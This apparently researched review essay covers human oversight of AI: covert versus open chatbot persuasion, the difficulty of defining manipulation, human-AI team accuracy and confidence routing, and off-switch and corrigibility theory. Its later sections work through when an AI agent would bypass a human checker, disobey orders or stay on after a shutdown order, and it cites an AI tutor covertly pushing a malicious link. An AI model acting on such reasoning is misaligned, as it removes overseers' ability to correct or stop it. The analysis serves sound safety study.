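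The covert chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. Four in ten people in that group never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and prompts to steer people towards economics. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to go on using it.

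Part of the gap comes from timing, since Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the effect of the covert arguments had weeks to fade. But even among people whose chats had offered an opening for a covert argument within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one. A company that argued harder, or trained its model to persuade, might have a larger effect, at a greater risk of exposure.

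An AI's effect on public opinion depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive it is. If an open conversation moves support by 21 points and 5% of voters have one, overall support moves by about 1 point, which is enough to decide a close election. At present, few people seek out such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

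### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had an AI respond to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

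*Just the Facts* (2026) questions how to interpret the original result. People had rated an AI-written summary of their belief, and the summary often included the evidence they had cited. Someone who still thought the moon landing was faked might therefore have lowered her rating because she had given up one bad argument for it. The paper repeats the experiment with less specific summaries. It also includes versions in which people know in advance that the AI will try to change their minds, and others in which they get a single message instead of a dialogue.

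Answering a person's own evidence is a legitimate way to change her mind, but it may not bring her closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, and in their experiments false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The value of these dialogues depends on whether the people who deploy them choose true conclusions to argue for and check the facts.

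### Can values go wrong on unfamiliar inputs?

An overseer needs values as well as beliefs, because she has to decide which outcomes count as harm. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the cryptographer Wei Dai argued that human values may fail the way trained models do. An image classifier that performs well on photographs like those in its training data can make absurd mistakes on unusual ones. Human values also developed in a limited range of situations, through evolution, upbringing and culture. Advanced AI could quickly confront people with options and moral arguments far outside that range, where their reactions may be unreliable.

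On Dai's account, this could happen even if the AI is trying to help. An AI that looks for whatever its user will like best is also, in effect, looking for things that fool her. Suppose her liking for an option equals its real value to her plus an error. Real value varies between options with a standard deviation of 1. For familiar options the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and for unfamiliar ones it is 2. If $v$ is real value and both quantities follow a bell curve around zero, then

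$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{liking}] = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2} \times \text{liking}$$

An AI searches 1,000 familiar options and 1,000 unfamiliar ones for a person, and picks the one she likes most from each group. Her liking for the familiar pick averages 3.6, and its real value to her averages 2.9. Her liking for the unfamiliar pick averages 7.2, twice as high, but its real value to her averages only 1.4, about half as much.

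The calculation assumes that "real value" exists apart from what she likes, and critics can challenge the analogy on that point. A photograph of a panda shows a panda whatever the classifier's output, but it's less clear what would make a person's considered moral judgement mistaken. One answer is that people recognise such errors by their own standards, for instance when a gambler wishes he had never discovered online poker. Another objection is that some of the best moral changes began with unfamiliar arguments. People who had grown up with slavery had to take the case against it seriously, and a rule of distrusting new arguments would have protected slavery. Dai's argument is a good reason to slow down when an AI proposes something very new, but not to refuse to consider it. Nobody has yet measured how often values fail in this way.

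### Manipulation and legitimate change

If people's values can change for better or worse, someone has to tell good changes from bad ones. Dai considers this harder than manipulating people. Developers training an AI to win people over can easily measure whether people now agree, but to train one to protect people, they need a definition of manipulation, and nobody has a satisfactory one. Sharma and colleagues argue that changing someone's behaviour or having her defer to advice isn't disempowering on its own, since people willingly accept both from doctors and teachers.

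Neither truthfulness nor openness is an adequate test of whether an AI's influence is acceptable. A chatbot can mislead people with well-chosen facts. Covert influence wrongs people by denying them the chance to resist, but in Velez and colleagues' experiment the open argument changed far more minds than covert influence did.

A more promising test is whether the person would approve of the change if she knew how it came about. But her answer may depend on when she is asked. After a successful manipulation, she judges the change by her new values and may well approve. Asking beforehand can rule out worthwhile changes, since a young man who despises opera might reject a course of listening that he would later be glad he took.

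One can also ask whether the process that changed someone's mind would have led to a different conclusion if the facts had been different. A good mathematics teacher can convince a class that a theorem is true but would struggle to convince them that it is false. Velez and colleagues' open chatbot moved supporters of basic income against it and opponents towards it, so a person's change of mind didn't show which side was right. The chatbot didn't necessarily manipulate them, because each group may have heard good arguments that it had previously missed. But someone who has just heard a persuasive case from an AI could ask it to argue the other side equally hard before she acts. If that persuades her too, her reaction to either case probably reflects the AI's skill at arguing more than the merits of that side.

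## Whether human review makes an AI's decisions more accurate

A skilled, attentive overseer who is hard to sway can still make an AI's decisions worse. Each override either corrects an error or risks creating one, so whether her overrides help overall depends on how her judgement compares with the AI's. Long before modern AI, psychologists made similar comparisons between human judgement and statistical formulas that a clerk could work out by hand.

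### People against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and a formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. By 1996 there were 136 such studies, and William Grove and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that formulas almost always matched or beat human judgement. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, and people in 6% to 16%. Part of the advantage comes from consistency, because a formula always gives the same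 prediction from the same data, while a psychologist may judge the same patient differently on different days.

Other reviews found a smaller advantage for statistical methods, or none. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate than the practitioners. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' judgement. Rules that missed fewer sick patients generally also classified fewer people as free of the disease.

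Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does almost every week, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Overseers sometimes have facts like this that an AI lacks. But a study of bail decisions suggests that people don't always use their extra information well.

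Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 750,000 defendants in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Judges there decide whom to release before trial based mainly on how likely the defendant is to return to court. The judges saw the defendants in person, while the researchers' model had only each defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. The researchers estimated that following the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates.

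A serious problem with these estimates is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge jails 40 who behave erratically in court and releases the other 60, of whom 6 miss their court date. A model trained on these outcomes would estimate a 10% risk for all 100. If 16 of the 40 would also have missed court, the true figure is 22%, and the model would release people the judge had good reason to hold.

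Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing lenient and stricter judges with similar caseloads. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe, and let the model choose which of them to jail until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. The model's choices would have prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did. The study's headline figures depend on the further assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records.

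Organisations face the same difficulty when they try to measure human oversight. If a bank's staff refuse a loan that an AI recommended, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Its records will show some of the errors that staff missed, but not how many good loans they refused.

### When overrides help

Let $L$ be the average loss an overseer avoids by catching an error, and $C$ the average loss when she overrides a correct answer. With an AI error rate of $p$, a catch rate of $h$ and a false override rate of $f$, her catches save $p\,h\,L$ per case on average and her false overrides cost $(1-p)\,f\,C$. Her overrides do more good than harm if

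$$p\,h\,L > (1-p)\,f\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{f\,C}{h\,L + f\,C}$$

In the first of Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who consulted the AI overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its correct ones. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, overriding at these rates helps only when the AI is wrong more than about 27% of the time (0.073/0.275). If an AI gave 1,000 answers and 50 were wrong, people would override about 10 of the wrong answers and about 69 of the correct ones. Even if they replaced all 10 wrong answers with the right ones, accuracy would fall from 95% to about 89%.

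The result is very different when a missed error does much more harm than a false override. If it does 100 times as much, those 10 catches prevent as much harm as 1,000 false overrides cause, and overriding helps once the AI is wrong more than about 0.4% of the time. The same calculation for Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows how much an overseer's motivation and feedback matter.

| Overseers | Catch rate | False override rate | Minimum AI error rate if both mistakes are equally costly | If a missed error costs 10 times as much | If it costs 100 times as much |
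|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 27% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 38% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 16% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

These thresholds assume that $h$ and $f$ stay the same as the AI's error rate changes, which is doubtful. The rates come only from puzzles where people chose to consult the AI, and about half of its answers were wrong. People overseeing a very accurate AI tend to check less, so they would probably catch a smaller share of its errors, though they might also reject fewer of its correct answers.

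The condition also treats $L$ as an average that includes failed corrections. Someone who rejects a wrong answer to a puzzle may replace it with another wrong answer, which can't happen with a yes-or-no question. The condition also leaves out the overseer's time. If $C$ is 1, $L$ is 100 and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, overriding at the Study 1 rates gains about 0.13 per case, so review isn't worth doing if the time it takes is worth more than 0.13 per case.

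The condition compares overriding the AI with accepting every answer, not with working alone. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, Shaw and Nave's participants would do much better than they did alone, but they would do even better by accepting every answer.

An overseer should override the AI if the chance that it is wrong exceeds $C/(C+L)$. This threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally harmful and about 1% when a missed error does 100 times as much harm. An overseer who judged these chances accurately and followed the rule could not make decisions worse on average, because she would override only when she could expect that to improve the outcome. If both mistakes are equally harmful, overrides that do more harm than good therefore suggest that she overestimates the evidence against the AI. In the example with 1,000 answers, the AI was wrong in only 10 (13%) of the 79 cases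 that people overrode.

### What hundreds of experiments show

Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the most widely cited test of this, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

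The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research team used the same design for several tasks, including identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. On birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

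Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the override condition predicts a similar split even if people are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both tasks. This is because a stronger AI leaves them fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake. The condition applies to nearly all the systems studied, since a human made the final decision in more than 95% of them.

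Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and there were early signs that the results were changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. However, a much larger update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and finds the same pattern as the older experiments.

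| Average effect, in standard deviations | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row of the update rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the update's 1,955 measured effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the finding and coding of papers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Still, a loss of 0.20 standard deviations remained after they removed experiments with unusual results. Results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank.

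The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts to each in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The newer finding is only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. But it fits the override condition, because a person who does her own part of the task isn't reviewing the AI's answers and so can't replace correct ones with wrong ones.

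Some recent experiments find that people and AI do better together than either does alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Working with OpenAI's GPT-4o raised their performance by 24 percentage points on average, and they did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

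### Doctors with AI, without it, and AI alone

Some of the best comparisons come from medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American physicians to write treatment plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The researchers scored each plan against specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions and penalized errors most heavily when they could cause severe harm.

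Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations from the AI. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than the AI did when they used it. So the physicians and the AI had different strengths, but the physicians lost much of the benefit of combining them by relying too little on the AI.

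The scoring probably favoured the AI somewhat. Most severe errors by AI systems were omissions, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if a plan implied it without stating it. A busy doctor may not write down follow-up advice that she would give the patient anyway. The doctors also worked from written cases, so they couldn't notice anything about a patient that wasn't in the file.

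Other studies have found similar results. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not make physicians' diagnoses more accurate, although the model alone outperformed the physicians. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which an AI outperformed about three-quarters of radiologists, yet radiologists who could see its predictions did no better on average than those who couldn't.

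The radiologists took the AI into account, but Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, says they gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own and didn't allow for both relying on much of the same information. Moehring suggests that a slightly less accurate AI, trained on information the radiologist doesn't have, could sometimes produce better joint decisions.

An AI can also help doctors a lot while introducing few new errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which doctors examined lung tissue with and without an AI that was right 97.7% of the time. The AI raised their odds of a correct diagnosis 2.31-fold, and only 0.6% of diagnoses went from right to wrong. This is strong evidence that the AI helped the doctors, but not that the doctors improved on the AI, which left them very few errors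 to correct.

### Sending each case to whoever is more likely to be right

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 2% of patients, so someone who always knew which to believe could reach 98%, the most that choosing between their answers can achieve. The possible gain is smaller if they tend to be wrong about the same patients. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats the correlation between errors as a central quantity, along with how well each party's confidence tracks whether it is right.

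One way to approach that maximum is to use the AI's answer when it is confident and a doctor's when it isn't. Suppose the AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 patients and correctly diagnoses 97% of them, but only 62% of the other 200. Alone, it diagnoses 900 patients (90%) correctly. If doctors are still right 80% of the time on those 200, sending those patients to doctors raises the total to 936, which is better than either could do alone.

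This can fail in two ways. First, if the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 patients are effectively a random sample. The AI would have diagnosed 180 of them correctly and the doctors get only 160 right, so the total falls to 880. Second, the AI's confidence may be informative, but the patients it is least sure about may also be hard for doctors to diagnose. If doctors are right about only 60% of them, the total is 896, slightly worse than leaving every diagnosis to the AI.

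A large Swedish trial of breast screening shows that a version of this approach can work in practice (Hernström et al., 2025). The trial included more than 100,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. For the other half, an AI scored each scan for risk, and generally two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores and one read the rest. Radiologists could also see the AI's findings on the riskier scans. Screening with the AI found 29% more cancers with about 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists still read nearly every scan, so the trial didn't test how the AI would perform alone.

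### A test on harder material

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing by confidence on a much wider range of problems. They collected 1,886 items, including science questions, long reading passages and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the items and rated their confidence. Xu and colleagues set aside one group of questions that were too easy for the AI, used 40% of the remaining items to choose the confidence thresholds, and tested the method on the other 952.

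The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%. Its gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone is about four items out of 952. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain could easily be luck.

Routing could not have raised accuracy much, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the method used achieved less than a twentieth of that improvement. Items that were hard for the AI also tended to be hard for people. On the test items where the AI was least confident, it was right only 37.7% of the time, while individuals working alone were right 28.4% of the time.

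Routing failed for a different reason on the deception items. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a model's scores are too high, a threshold that looks safe will let too many errors through, but developers can correct this by rescaling the scores to match past results. Rescaling doesn't help if the scores are no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that reported 77% confidence in every answer and was right 77% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help reviewers decide which answers to check.

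The AI's confidence was almost that uninformative on the deception items, which are the items most like the job of an overseer who has to notice when an AI is misbehaving. On a sample from the whole collection, a randomly chosen correct answer from the AI had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. On the deception items, this happened about 50% of the time, as it would by chance.

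Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the low-confidence items by showing them the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right, but only 5.3 points when it was wrong. The smaller gain could be chance, so the help did not clearly make people better at catching errors. People still adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

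A second kind of help was to split each question into smaller ones and ask people only about those the AI was unsure of. This improved results on questions that required looking up several separate facts, but every answer on the deception items was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. The system produced ten smaller questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

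The participants weren't experts, and GPT-5-mini was only one fairly small model, so specialists working with another system might do better or worse. The errors suggest that an organisation could assign cases by type, without relying on the AI's confidence. In the conversations with a hidden agenda, people tended to notice social manipulation, such as attempts to extract someone's email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats, such as suspicious links. But there were few such conversations, and people's overall lead over the AI on them came from a single test item.

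Gérard Cachon, whose work on incentives explains why people stop checking a reliable AI, describes knowing which tasks to leave to an AI as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output. A radiologist with this skill might let the software handle large bleeds and read the scans herself when she suspects a small one. To develop this skill, she needs up-to-date records of the software's errors by type of bleed.

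## When a machine should defer to a fallible human: the off-switch game

A radiologist who leaves large bleeds to her software has chosen which of its findings to check. An AI agent may be able to choose for itself which of its actions a person checks. For instance, a coding agent that can edit its own permission settings could stop asking the programmer for approval before it runs commands. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on its goals and on how well it expects the programmer to judge those commands.

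A machine with almost any goal has some reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is trying to satisfy a human's preferences, is unsure what those preferences are, and expects the human to act on them reasonably well.

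### How the game works

Suppose a robot can delete a folder of old files at once, switch itself off, or propose the deletion and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The deletion is worth $U$ to the human, which may be negative, and switching the robot off is worth 0. She knows $U$, but the robot has only beliefs about how likely each value is. The robot receives the same payoff as the human, so the best outcome for her is also the best outcome for the robot.

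Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the robot's beliefs about $U$. The first term is the expected value of waiting, since she lets the action through with probability $\pi(U)$ and otherwise stops it, for a payoff of 0. The second term is the value of the robot's best alternative, which is either acting at once, worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, or switching itself off, worth 0. The robot does best to defer when $\Delta$ is positive.

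A perfectly rational human allows every action that would benefit her and stops every action that would harm her. Waiting therefore yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Acting at once yields $U$ even when it is negative, and switching off always yields 0. Waiting is never worse than either, and it is strictly better on average if the robot assigns some probability to both cases, even if it assigns 99% to the action being good.

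The same reasoning shows that free information can't hurt a decision-maker who uses it well. But Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain it would learn the human's actual preferences.

A robot that is certain of her preferences has nothing to learn from her decision. If it is certain that the deletion is worth 10, and she would wrongly stop one such deletion in a hundred, waiting for her is worth only 9.9 on average. If it is certain that the deletion is harmful, and she might allow it, the robot does better to switch itself off. It is willing to defer only if she never makes a mistake, and even then it gains nothing by waiting.

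### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. To model less extreme cases, they use a "noisily rational" human, who usually chooses well but sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth $U$ with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

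The parameter $\beta$ measures how unreliable she is. Her choices approach perfect rationality as $\beta$ approaches 0 and become closer to random as it grows. If $\beta$ is 10, she allows an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and an action worth 50 more than 99% of the time.

If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

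Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply her chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the gain from her responding to the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when the two terms balance. The robot is willing to defer if

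$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Suppose the robot expects the action to be worth 4. If its estimate has a standard deviation of 10, it will defer to anyone whose $\beta$ is at most 12.5, which includes a person who judges actions worth 10 or −10 correctly only 69% of the time. If the robot is more confident, with a standard deviation of 5, the limit on $\beta$ falls to about 3.1, and the person must judge such actions correctly 96% of the time.

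Noisy rationality overrates real overseers, because it makes their worst mistakes the rarest. Someone who wrongly stops 20% of actions worth 10 has a $\beta$ of about 7.2, so by the formula she would stop 99.9% of actions worth −50. Yet Anthropic's paid testers let through most of the commands that were clearly dangerous, and someone who isn't paying attention will miss a bad action however high the stakes are. A more realistic model sets the human's catch rate $h$ and false override rate $f$ directly.

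### A case with two outcomes

Suppose that deleting the folder is worth 10 with probability 0.9, because it frees space, and −50 with probability 0.1, because the folder contains the only copy of something important. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the robot asks a human who stops 60% of harmful deletions and 20% of good ones, deferring is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 0.4 \times 50 = 5.2$$

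so the robot defers. If she stops only 30% of harmful deletions, deferring is worth 7.2 − 3.5 = 3.7, so the robot acts without asking. This is the override condition seen from the robot's side: with $f$ at 20%, asking beats acting only if $h$ is above 36%.

The robot's choice also depends on how likely it thinks harm is.

| Chance of harm | Act at once | Ask a human with h = 0.6 | Ask a human with h = 0.3 | Switch off |
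|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 15% | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 30% | −8.0 | −0.4 | −4.9 | 0 |

Now suppose the robot believes that the chance of harm is 10% when it is really 30%. It bypasses the weaker human because acting seems to be worth 4 and asking her only 3.7. At the true 30%, acting is worth −8, asking her −4.9, and staying off 0. The robot's overconfidence leads it to choose a bad action and to bypass the person who might have stopped it. Asking the stronger human would cut the loss from 8 to 0.4, but a robot that put the chance of harm at 5% would bypass her too.

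Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. If it believed the chance of harm was 30% when the true chance was 10%, it would switch itself off and give up the 5.2 it could have gained by asking the stronger human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty does more damage when the robot has more actions to choose from.

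The two-outcome calculation can also be used when an action has more than two possible outcomes. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and a noisily rational human. They concluded that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case. The averages are enough only if the human is as likely to misjudge a small harm as a large one, and a small benefit as a large one.

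Wängberg and colleagues model a human mistake as a rational choice by someone who wants the opposite of what the human wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive. It is, but the calculation depends only on how often the human makes mistakes.

### Should robots obey?

A robot that learns what someone wants can sometimes serve her better by disobeying an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who makes mistakes but is more likely to give an order the better it serves her. The robot uses her orders to estimate how much she cares about each feature of an outcome, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate. If its model of her is right, the best such robot never does worse on average than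 one that obeys every order, and it does better if she makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the larger its advantage eventually becomes, although it learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

A wrong model of the person can reverse this result. Suppose a woman asks an AI to book a trip. The AI's model of her includes price and travel time but not her wish to avoid flying. She tells it to book the train, which is slower and more expensive than flying. However the AI weighs price and time, the flight looks better, so it treats her instruction as a mistake and books a flight.

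In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out things the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually outperformed the blindly obedient ones. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore err on the side of including too many features in the robot's model.

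Misjudging how often the human errs matters less for a simple robot that adopts whatever preferences make her orders most likely. If it assumes the wrong $\beta$, all its estimates grow or shrink by the same factor, so its ranking of actions doesn't change. The wrong $\beta$ can change the ranking of the theoretically optimal robot, which also takes its prior beliefs into account.

The simple robot also follows a first order whenever any preferences could justify it. Milli and colleagues use this property to test the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders, then checks how many it would have refused if each had come first. If it would have refused many of them, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when the model lacked features and did no lasting harm when it had them all. Milli and colleagues conclude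 that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

In the folder example, making the robot ask the weaker human loses 0.3 per deletion compared with acting if the chance of harm is really 10%, but saves 3.1 if it is really 30%. A designer who must choose between these two policies should therefore make the robot ask if there is more than about a 9% chance that 30% is the right figure.

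### The model-error objection

A robot could include that 9% doubt in its calculation, and would then ask without being forced to. But its program limits what it can doubt. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which, and a working robot follows her advice. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot counts the −50 as +54. The risky action then looks better to the robot than the safe one, whatever she advises.

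This fault leads to disaster 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. All the other cases add at most 1.45 to the average, so people would be better off without the robot. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it, because the faulty robot still calculates a gain from carrying on.

A switch that works regardless of the robot's calculations lets the human order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But this protection fails if the robot can bypass the switch. Rewarding the robot for shutting down isn't a good solution either, because a robot that works properly would then shut down too.

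Milli and colleagues' test can miss errors of this kind. Suppose a robot's model treats archiving a folder and deleting it as the same action. The human archives folders ten times, and the robot correctly predicts "remove the folder" each time. It passes the test, then starts deleting folders instead of archiving them. More experience may not correct it. According to *Epistemic Traps* (2026), an agent with a wrong model can settle into bad behaviour that is rational by its own beliefs.

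Carey's objection shows that the theorem offers the least protection when something has gone wrong that the designers didn't foresee, which is when people most need an off switch. It doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. Every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, as one reply in the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out, but some methods depend on far fewer things going right. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module.

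In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes making deference a separate objective that ranks above the robot's task. The robot would then ask even the weaker human, although it expected 3.7 from asking and 4 from acting without asking. It would no longer have a reason to bypass her if it misjudged the value of deleting folders, but it could still have one if it was wrong about what counts as deferring.

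### Repeated choices, private information and several machines

The original game also assumes that asking the human has no downside. In the folder example, asking the stronger human adds 1.2 to the expected value, so the robot should act without her if the interruption itself takes away more than that. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if asking causes any loss, a robot certain of the human's preferences never asks, even if she is perfectly rational. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned her preferences from 30 imperfect choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while robots that also kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

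A robot that distrusts someone's judgement could ask her again instead of bypassing her. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a robot that allows for human mistakes asks for repeated confirmation and then obeys. If the weaker human must confirm that she wants to stop a deletion, and her two answers are independent, she stops only 4% of good deletions, but also only 9% of harmful ones. Deferring is then worth 4.09, slightly more than acting, so the robot leaves the switch alone, though partly because having to confirm makes her less able to stop it.

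When the game has many rounds, a robot may have a reason to ignore a shutdown order even if it accepts the human's verdict on its proposal. Freedman and Gleave describe a robot with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but it stays on so that it can propose the second. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "off" solves this problem, because she can then reject a proposal without ending the game. The robots in Freedman and Gleave's examples typically pause or ask for more information, and are unlikely to carry out a rejected action.

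A robot that keeps learning what people want may eventually become certain and have no more reason to ask. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. It may be harmless if the robot has learned the right preferences. But if the robot is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may treat her request for chocolate as a mistake.

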